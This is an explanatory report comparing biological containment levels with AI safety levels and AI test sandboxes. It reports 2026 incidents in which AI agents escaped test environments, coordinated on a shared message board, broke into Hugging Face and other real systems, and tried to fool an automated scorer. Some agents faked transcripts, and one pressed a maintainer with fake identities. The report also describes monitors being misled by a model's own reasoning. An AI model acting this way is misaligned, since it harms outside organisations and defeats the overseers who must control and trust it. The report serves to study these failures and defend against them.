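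July had been exceptionally wet, and the rain could have forced contaminated water out of the drains and into the soil. Builders' lorries could drive over that soil and leave the site without adequate controls. The investigators thought it likely that a lorry had carried infected mud onto a road near the first farm. They couldn't prove each step or establish for certain which organisation the virus had come from. By the end of September, eight farms had infected animals.

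The virus bypassed the cabinets, filters and sealed rooms, which could all have worked as intended. Merial grew it in thousands of litres and the institute in millilitres, but both sent their waste through the same pipes. The site's users had known for years that the drains were a concern but had not settled who should maintain a key section. The laboratories had the correct containment level, but containment in effect also depended on the drains, which were a much weaker barrier.

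Safety reviewers could look for the same pattern by tracing everything that leaves a contained area, including through routes that several projects share, such as the package server in OpenAI's July 2026 tests. Tradeline's *Latest BMBL Edition Offers Enhanced Guidelines for Biosafety Facilities* (2022) reports that the sixth edition of the American biosafety manual gave new attention to containing diseases of farm animals.

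### How Anthropic adapted the levels

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels loosely on biosafety levels. Level 1 was for systems with no realistic potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered the chatbots of the time, which might show early signs of dangerous knowledge but gave little practical help beyond what a search engine could. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that had some ability to act on their own.

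At level 2, Anthropic had to publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, train the model to refuse harmful requests, give people a way to report flaws, and protect the weights from opportunistic thieves. Level 3 required much stronger security, enough to resist capable criminal groups. The released model also had to withstand expert testers' attempts to get help causing a catastrophe. Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level.

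This first version used the same levels for models and for safeguards. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company separated the two in October 2024. From then on, capability thresholds described what a model could do, and an AI Safety Level meant a set of protections. This let Anthropic strengthen the protections for one dangerous ability without treating the model as dangerous in every way. Biologists draw much the same distinction between an organism's risk group and the containment level used when working with it.

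On a page about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) preserves its plans for level 3. The protections for released models had four layers:

- control over who may use a model, and with which safeguards
- classifiers, AI systems that screen requests and answers as they appear
- slower monitoring that examines the answers in more depth
- procedures for finding and fixing jailbreaks, the prompts that get round a model's safeguards

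Anthropic planned to protect its model weights by requiring more than one person's approval for access, allowing only approved software on staff computers, and planting fake weights to expose intruders.

The barriers in the AI levels borrowed from biosafety mostly limit what customers can get from a model or protect its weights from theft. A biosafety level, by contrast, applies as soon as someone opens the vial. When researchers run a model without safeguards, the classifiers meant for customers don't protect them, so they depend on the sandbox. The borrowed levels therefore covered the release of a model better than experiments on it.

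Anthropic activated level 3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. Earlier that month, it had narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the threat came from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft. This reasoning is plausible, but a company that writes its own levels can change one shortly before it has to meet it, and outsiders then have to judge whether the reason was good enough.

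### Why version 3 abandoned the ladder

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 on 24 February 2026 and said that the levels had achieved some of their purpose. Having to meet level 3 had pushed its staff to develop better classifiers, and other companies had adopted similar policies. The company gave three reasons for restructuring the policy anyway.

The thresholds were much more ambiguous than the developer had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't establish that the risk was high. The developer supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out how high the risk was. Those results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

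Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act. But federal action was slow, and Anthropic had a weak case to make because it was uncertain about the thresholds. Finally, a single company might be unable to meet the requirements of higher levels. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security able to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

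Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For future capabilities, it replaces lists of controls with a call for strong arguments that the risk is low. Most of these provisions are only recommendations to the industry. Version 3 also adds regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, keeps this structure. It uses AI Safety Levels only for protections that already exist and describes fixed lists for future models as "overly rigid".

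Biology has some precedent for this, since the biosafety manual also leaves much to risk assessment. But a biosafety assessor starts from a written minimum for each of the four levels and adds to it, whereas Anthropic kept its written minimum for level 3 and removed the steps above it.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy institute, were most concerned that the company no longer implied it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. The earlier commitment had made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate protection, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release would not have the same effect.

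Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably, partly because the old one gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. Such a declaration could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The old commitment also had an escape clause that let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. Williams and Freund preferred an honest account of these limits to a promise the company probably wouldn't keep, though they noted that the new reports still depend largely on Anthropic assessing itself.

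OpenAI and Google DeepMind set separate thresholds for each kind of danger rather than a single scale for the whole model. OpenAI's Critical level comes closest to a biosafety level, because it applies before any release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines Critical Capability Levels in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and harmful manipulation. It also sets earlier alert points to warn testers before a model reaches one of these levels. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, and Google DeepMind stresses that its measures work best if the whole industry adopts them.

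### A threshold that nobody could place

In November 2026, Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for AI to double the rate of progress. In an example from Anthropic's policy, normal progress makes training 9 times more effective in a year, through 3 times the computing power and methods 3 times as efficient. Two years at that rate would make training 81 times more effective, so the rate of progress has doubled if developers achieve that gain in one year.

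METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used the company's private figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean about a 76-fold improvement in a year instead of an 81-fold one, and no measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

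Anthropic based its November decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The two positions are compatible because acceleration counts under the policy whether the company observes it or expects it.

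Basing the decision on a forecast has the advantage that people can make it before the models are in use, whereas they can measure a doubling of progress only after the models responsible are already at work. It is also closer to biosafety practice, in which people choose the level before the experiment. But the decision is hard to check because, Zinner reports, Anthropic had some of the forecasts withheld from METR's published assessment, so outsiders can read the decision but not most of the evidence for it.

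A fixed ladder would not have removed this ambiguity, but more would have depended on whether the threshold was met. Under version 3, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to research stronger security, keep much fuller records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically and, in some cases, get outside review, but it does not commit the company to stop.

### Manheim's objection to the comparison

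In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, David Manheim argues that the differences between biological risk and AI risk matter more than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and which researchers increasingly understand, whereas an AI system could do harm through computers, infrastructure, markets or politics, few of which are known to withstand attack. Health services have decades of experience in limiting epidemics, while ways of limiting harm from AI are mostly theoretical. Biologists also have established standards for safe work and reporting, and a personal reason to follow them, because a careless researcher may be the first to fall ill.

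An engineer who designs a level 4 laboratory can list the ways a virus could get out: air, water, solid waste, equipment, animals and people. Nobody has such a complete list for an AI agent with tools. Judging by Pirbright, listing the routes is easier than blocking them, but the investigators there at least knew which routes to examine.

Biologists also consider treatment, reserving level 4 largely for infections that doctors can neither prevent nor cure. Developers applying that test to AI would have to ask whether anyone could reverse the harm. If they don't know, the same logic would favour a higher level.

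Manheim's argument about standards is somewhat weaker now than when he wrote it. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. AI researchers' personal incentives still differ from those of people who handle hazardous materials, because a researcher whose model escapes a sandbox is unlikely to be the first person harmed.

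Readers who replied to Manheim thought he was judging the analogy too broadly. One pointed out that pathogens can also harm agriculture and ecosystems, as happened with the cattle in Surrey. Another argued that a difference between two things matters only if it undermines the specific point of the comparison. Manheim accepted that careful comparisons can help, but he objected to sweeping claims, such as that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate pathogens.

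On that view, AI Safety Levels can work only if developers can judge the danger well enough, and early enough, to have the right barriers ready. AI doesn't have to spread like a virus or have a virus's effects for the scheme to work.

### Choosing a level before anyone knows the hazard

The comparison between hazardous-materials research and frontier AI looks weakest when it comes to assigning containment levels. A scientist who orders a known virus can look up its risk group before it arrives. AI developers have no equivalent classification to consult, and if they base the level on test results, they can set it only after the experiment that created the danger.

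New pathogens begin without a classification. A chart of biosafety levels from North Dakota State University puts close relatives of known level 4 organisms in level 4 until data justify a change, along with related organisms whose risk of transmission is unknown. Florida State University's *BSL-4* explains that once there are enough data, work may continue at that level or move to a lower one. The organisers of the Asilomar conference took a similar approach to the whole field of recombinant DNA research. Biologists planning gain-of-function research must choose a level for an organism that doesn't exist yet, based on what they expect the experiment to produce.

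An AI developer could follow the same rule. A new model's closest relative is usually its predecessor, so training and testing would begin with at least the protections the predecessor needed, or the next level up if the predecessor was near a threshold. Anthropic has done some of this. It applied level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 while still uncertain whether the model needed them. By the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that models had reached the next threshold, so Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

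The rule works less well for AI, partly because it depends on having a higher level to move up to. A laboratory with a strange new virus can send it to an existing level 4 building, but RAND has so far only described its top level of security. A developer who concludes that a model might need that level can only wait or accept weaker protection.

Relatedness is also a less reliable guide to hazard for AI models than for viruses. Closely related viruses often infect in similar ways, but two AI models of similar size can behave very differently after reinforcement learning. A developer would therefore have to treat a major change in training as a reason to raise the provisional containment level.

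The third problem is that evidence about AI models goes out of date quickly. Biologists can lower the containment level for a virus after a few years of study because the findings usually remain true of that virus. By the time an AI developer has studied one model for that long, the developer has moved on to a more capable one. Developers as cautious as the scientists at Asilomar might therefore spend years at the provisional level without ever having enough evidence to relax it. Early forecasts of capability therefore matter more than they do in biology, and wrong forecasts do more harm.

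The timing of protections also matters. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve its alignment work. No incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei was prepared to extend it.

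This follows laboratory practice, where the barriers are in place before the organism arrives. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable ones. Two weeks is enough time to run many tests, but it is much shorter than the biological studies that the company found too slow to settle its thresholds.

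## Containing a system that can look for a way out

Whatever level of containment a developer chooses, the sandbox has to hold even if the AI system inside it probes for gaps. Most laboratory barriers, by contrast, have to withstand pressure, leakage or human error, which engineers can estimate in advance. In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against real outside systems. OpenAI's agents broke through a closed boundary, Anthropic's used a connection that someone had left open by mistake, and the UK AI Security Institute had given its agents internet access on purpose.

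### Passive and searched barriers

Suppose a wall has a gap that covers one ten-thousandth of its surface. A particle that hits the wall at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going through, and engineers might reasonably accept that. An agent that tries a different place each time will find the gap within 10,000 tries. If 100 agents divide the wall between them and share what they learn, none needs more than 100 tries. A network boundary that blocks 99.99% of possible routes may therefore not stop an agent that has time to try them all, even though a filter that stops 99.99% of particles is a good one.

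A barrier's good record is also weaker evidence of safety when the contained system can search the barrier for flaws. A wall that has survived a hundred similar blasts undamaged will probably survive another, but a sandbox that has held a hundred weak models may fail with a stronger one that finds a flaw the others missed.

The virus at Pirbright escaped through drains that happened to be cracked. OpenAI's agents also got out through a shared service, but they found its flaws by trial and error and told one another what worked.

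### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The internal service that supplied OpenAI's agents with software packages was part of the barrier around them. Many agents shared a login that let them write files to the service as well as read from it.

On 8 May 2026, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't open. According to OpenAI, it tried to reach them through the package service. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet, partly with the help of the notes. An internal team noticed some of this activity at about that time.

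On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity test used another flaw to gain administrator control of the service. The next day, staff traced an alert to the test but let the test continue. On 4 July, the service failed under the agents' heavy use. Staff investigated, found an unauthorised user account and took the service offline. On 5 and 6 July, they rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new work and blocked the flaws they knew about. The leaders responsible for incidents did not yet know that agents had been using the service as a message board, or why that mattered.

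Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service, and later that day they used a different feature of the service to set up a new message board. The research model behind most of this activity had trained during the weeks when the earlier board and internet access were available. The repair closed particular holes in the service but could not remove whatever the model had learned about using it.

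On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in public data and posted them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained internal passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about other activity in its systems.

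That other activity came from agents running on a different model. They found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service and used them to regain administrator control. One agent's search for a way out can therefore weaken a barrier against later agents, even after the first agent has stopped running.

### The investigators' account of the motive

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. METR reported that the roughly 1,200 agents on the main board sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

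Each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published paper about the test and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. They spent most of the following days looking for ways to fool this check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding other runs of the same test there and learning from them how the scorer worked.

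OpenAI had not switched the check on. The agents could probably have submitted their flags on the first evening and passed. A security team that had listed everything valuable outside the sandbox would probably not have guessed that agents would break into another company to get past a check that was not on.

Agents also tried to alter their own transcripts, the records of their reasoning and actions. At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in doing this. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes the investigators found were obvious small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. More successful fakes could have left the investigators without reliable evidence.

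The investigators had limited access. They spent six days on site over three visits; OpenAI had originally planned two days. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They could not examine the notes from May, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. They also could not question the main research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they stated that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the cases they marked. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

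The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. They noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. Their counts are fairly reliable, since they traced well over 95% of a sample of messages to agents in their data. Their account of the motive is less certain because it depends more on AI summaries and on what the agents wrote about themselves. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes the limits on the investigation as more frightening than the incident.

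### Tasks with no honest solution

Of the tasks discussed on the board, 198 (93%) were unsolved, and many of these were probably impossible. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. The creators included these programs unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable.

Impossible tasks put more strain on a sandbox because cheating can score better than honest work. In a hypothetical scoring scheme, a correct answer scores 1 and a failure scores 0. If a task is solvable, honest work might succeed 60% of the time and cheating 5%, so honest work scores better on average. If the task is impossible, honest work scores 0 and cheating still averages 0.05. If the testers award 0.3 for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, reporting becomes the better choice. A model can carry such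 habits from training into tests where its score has no effect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Difficult tasks without a safe exit".

Impossible tasks are only part of the explanation. If OpenAI had spread just 20,000 of its agents evenly over the tasks, more than 4,000 would have received an unsolved one, several times the number that joined the board. Some of the others may never have found the board, and some may have given up or kept working honestly.

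### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes six runs in which models broke into the real systems of three organisations. A partner company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models had no barrier to defeat. They entered the outside systems by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords.

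The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four runs | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository | Considered that the internet might be real, then concluded that it was simulated |
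| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually recognised that the target was real and stopped |

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. It then treated the year shown on the systems, 2026, as evidence that they were staged.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had received false information about their surroundings, and realistic targets are normal in cybersecurity exercises. The most recent of the three models had also stopped on its own, which made the company cautiously optimistic.

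The company revised this view in September. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, its staff found a set of runs that their first search had missed. One run, from January, contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

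Anthropic also tested its July explanation by restarting models from points within the first three incidents and changing the evidence they saw. Clearer signs of a real target made Mythos 5 mention possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. The research model usually continued the attack when restarted, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

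Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. The restarts are better evidence than those statements because they show which information changes a model's actions. The open connection still mattered, since without it none of the models could have reached a real target.

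The incidents were also narrower than OpenAI's. Anthropic found no agents working together, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide what the models had done. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show how they would behave on the real internet.

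These findings come from Anthropic's examination of its own models. METR agreed to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period, but it does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses a document that Anthropic wrote in August. The review is based on that document alone, so it is not an independent check of the four incidents.

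### Open internet access at the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a test on simulated networks. In 10 of them, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet.

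Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. However, most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent's sustained effort to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. In others, an agent exceeded its limits even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not explicitly prohibited attacks on outsiders because this had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

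| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended internet access | None | None | Open |
| Contact between agents | A message board with about 1,200 participants | None found | Some left messages that later agents used |
| Time before the tester learned of the attack | About nine days | About seven months in the longest case | About three days at most |

In all three cases, the testers could have limited the harm by noticing sooner, because an agent that has found a way out can do much more in nine days than in an hour.

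### New rules for test environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In August, the company set new rules for its own staff and for partners that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. By default, these tests now run without internet access, and their only outside connection is to the model itself. Testers should check this before every evaluation. A proper check would have caught the open connection in Anthropic's incidents, but it wouldn't necessarily have revealed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service.

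To find flaws in a sandbox, Anthropic asks partners to have the model attack it before the evaluation begins. The model first studies the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to get out, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This test should run without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Explosives teams similarly test equipment by loading it beyond its rating before a firing.

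Such tests need many attempts. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the testers can be about 95% confident that the escape rate is below 0.3%. A rate just under that could still produce nearly 60 escapes in an evaluation with 20,000 runs. The result also applies only if the model tries as hard to escape during the test as it would during the evaluation.

OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers separated from the real machine they run on. Two independent sets of network controls surround these virtual machines, one at the sandbox and one at the wider cluster of computers. The company is also isolating or replacing shared services that could be used to bypass both.

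Extra layers of containment protect less well against an agent searching for a way out than against accidents. Two independent layers, like a laboratory's cabinet and building, rarely fail by chance in the same experiment. But an agent that gets past one layer can often keep its position and start on the next. If each layer takes 1,000 tries on average, such an agent needs about 2,000 tries to pass both.

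The extra layer does give people time to respond. If staff notice the breach of the first layer and stop the agent within 100 further tries, it has about a 10% chance of breaching the second. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

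Anthropic's live monitor goes further by blocking a suspicious action before it takes effect, ending the task and alerting a person. But a model's reasoning can mislead monitors that read it. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, they missed it because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The live monitors did catch such behaviour. Anthropic also asks partners to monitor actions and network traffic, which can show a connection to a real system regardless of how the model describes it.

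Testers should confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, and each prompt should specify which targets and actions are permitted. Anthropic wants boundaries phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which apply whether or not a connection works, instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access". If the claim is false, a model that finds a working connection may conclude that everything beyond it is simulated.

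Instructions can't replace a barrier. OpenAI's agents had clear instructions to use only the specified flaw, and they discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. AISI therefore advises evaluators to limit in advance what an agent could do if it went beyond its instructions, so that containment doesn't depend on the model choosing to leave the boundaries alone.

### Ordinary security failures or a growing problem

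These can reasonably be called ordinary security failures, since any competent security team would recognise them and know how to correct most of them. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI gave many agents the same login, resumed testing before its incident leaders knew about the message board, and ran the tests without the safeguards it uses in its products. At Hugging Face, the agents started with passwords people had left in public.

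Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, thinks better security alone will not be enough. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra calls an exclusive focus on securing test environments a "losing battle", because the agents "are going to be much more capable in six months". July's events partly support this view. After OpenAI rebuilt its package service and resumed the tests, agents found another way to the internet within about a day. The agents also exploited flaws unknown to the software's maker.

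Suppose a sandbox has 10 flaws, and the agents in an evaluation have a 1% chance of finding each one. On average, they will find 0.1 flaws per evaluation. Suppose the developer then removes five of the flaws, but the next model's agents have a 4% chance of finding each of the remaining five. The average rises to 0.2, so the risk of an escape roughly doubles even though the sandbox has improved.

Developers can also use stronger models to find the flaws first, as both companies have begun to do. Developers have an advantage because they know how the sandbox works and can search it before the evaluation starts. This should work best for a simple sandbox with few tools and no shared services, because there is less to search. Realistic tests of capable agents need more tools and connections, which create more places for flaws. It would therefore be sensible to approve a sandbox only for models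 that have tried and failed to break it, and to repeat the test whenever a stronger model arrives.

Cotra wants developers to train models that have no motive to cheat on tests, under standards that apply to every company. Anthropic wants its models to behave well even when other protections fail. Its newer models take harmful actions less often, which suggests that training can help, but a rate of 30% is still far too high to go without a sandbox. Developers also need a dependable sandbox to find out whether the training has worked.

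## Stand-ins, weakened versions and deliberately dangerous ones

If a sandbox might fail, researchers can reduce the risk by putting something less dangerous inside it. A stand-in is a harmless or weakened substitute for something more dangerous that they want to learn about. It must share the property they want to study and lack the property that causes harm.

Explosives work uses inert simulants, which match a real explosive in properties such as density and stiffness but can't explode. A test team can use one to practise an assembly or check that a clamp holds, as in the dry runs that the Department of Energy requires for some new equipment. The team can't use it to find out whether the clamp would set off the real explosive, because the simulant's makers left out the explosive's sensitivity.

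A stand-in is harder to find when the property under study is the harmful one. Researchers can't measure the violence of a detonation, for example, with a material that doesn't detonate. In such cases they have to weaken the hazard or work with the dangerous thing itself.

### Bacteria designed to die outside the laboratory

In June 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack learned that Paul Berg's laboratory planned to put DNA from a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack worried that the experiment might cause cancer in people (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*).

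The NIH's 1976 rules, issued after the Asilomar conference, combined secure laboratories with weakened bacteria. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes three levels of this "biological containment". The lowest, EK1, used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2 and EK3, scientists disabled K-12 further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile and dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They had to give the NIH data on how well the bacteria survived.

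Later rules set a numerical limit on this. For EK2 systems that carry the foreign DNA in a virus that infects bacteria, NIH's *Appendix I* allows no more than one virus particle in 100 million to perpetuate the DNA under conditions that imitate the natural environment. A flask with a trillion particles could still contain 10,000 that do so, so researchers also need physical barriers.

### The polyoma experiments

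At the NIH, Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested a stand-in for one of the worst cases that the 1976 rules were meant to prevent, in which gut bacteria spread a human tumour virus. They put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes cancer in mice, into disabled *E. coli* and checked whether the bacteria could infect mice. Mice are polyoma's natural host, so an infection would be easy to detect.

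The researchers planned to use EK2 bacteria inside a P4 laboratory, the most secure kind, where scientists work through gloves attached to airtight cabinets. The site was Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the NIH was converting abandoned germ-warfare laboratories, according to Time's *Doomsday*. In May 1977 a suit was filed on behalf of a local child to stop the work. Environmental Law Reporter's *Mack v. Califano* (1978) records the plaintiff's argument that even a tiny release would threaten life and health. The government replied that the plaintiff's experts had wrongly assumed the researchers would use a common strain of *E. coli*. The court allowed the experiment in February 1978.

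The team's results, published in *Science* in 1979, showed that putting the viral DNA into bacteria made it much less dangerous. Mice that swallowed the live bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. Some forms of the purified recombinant DNA did infect mice when injected, but far less readily than the virus itself.

Disabled bacteria could have biased the test towards a reassuring result, since they die sooner than healthy ones and have less time to pass on DNA. The injections partly reduced this bias because they did not depend on the bacteria surviving in the gut.

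By then the NIH was already relaxing its rules. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, writes that the rules clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. Participants at a workshop in June 1977 agreed that K-12 was harmless. According to the National Library of Medicine, the scientist Roy Curtiss, who had at first agreed to the moratorium on such experiments, also came to favour easier rules for K-12. But the NIH had not included a procedure for revising the rules, and they stayed practically frozen for two and a half years.

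The first general relaxation took effect in January 1979, shortly before the polyoma papers appeared, so it can't have been based on the published results. In January 1980, after publication, the NIH lowered the physical containment for some K-12 experiments. The Congressional Research Service (1982), a research office of the US Congress, reports that about 80% of recombinant DNA studies used this strain. Talbot credits risk-assessment experiments with part of the scientific support for the changes over time. A failed attempt to cause harm is stronger evidence for loosening a rule than years of ordinary work without an accident, because ordinary work may never create the conditions for one.

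### Bird flu and the rules on gain-of-function research

The polyoma team put a known virus into a weaker host. In 2011 two other teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, gave H5N1 bird flu viruses a new ability to spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from person to person. The researchers wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people, and which genetic changes could warn health officials that this was happening.

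Researchers used ferrets as a stand-in for people because flu affects them in a similar way. None of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died, which was mildly reassuring, but nobody could safely test whether the virus would behave the same way in people.

A US advisory board at first wanted the teams to leave out key details, but in 2012 it supported publishing revised versions of both papers. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments for about a year. In October 2014, after accidents in federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function work on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review of such work before funding it.

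On 5 May 2025 a presidential order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Two days later the NIH announced that it would no longer accept applications for such research (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The White House then missed its own deadline for a permanent policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told *Reason* magazine (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

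The permanent policy came out in July 2026. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that it is based on an experiment's possible consequences, whereas earlier rules centred on a list of regulated pathogens. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) bars federal funding for work that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one. These include making a biological agent more harmful, easier to transmit or able to infect different hosts. The ban applies only if the work could also have serious consequences for society. Without that condition, it might cover the common practice of adapting a human virus to mice to test a vaccine.

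Better containment does not make a prohibited experiment acceptable. If a project might produce one of the seven outcomes, an independent body must first review it to confirm that it falls outside the ban. Under the policy, the scientists must submit a plan for preventing the dangerous result rather than one for producing it safely. If funded work unexpectedly meets the definition, they must stop it immediately and report it within 24 hours.

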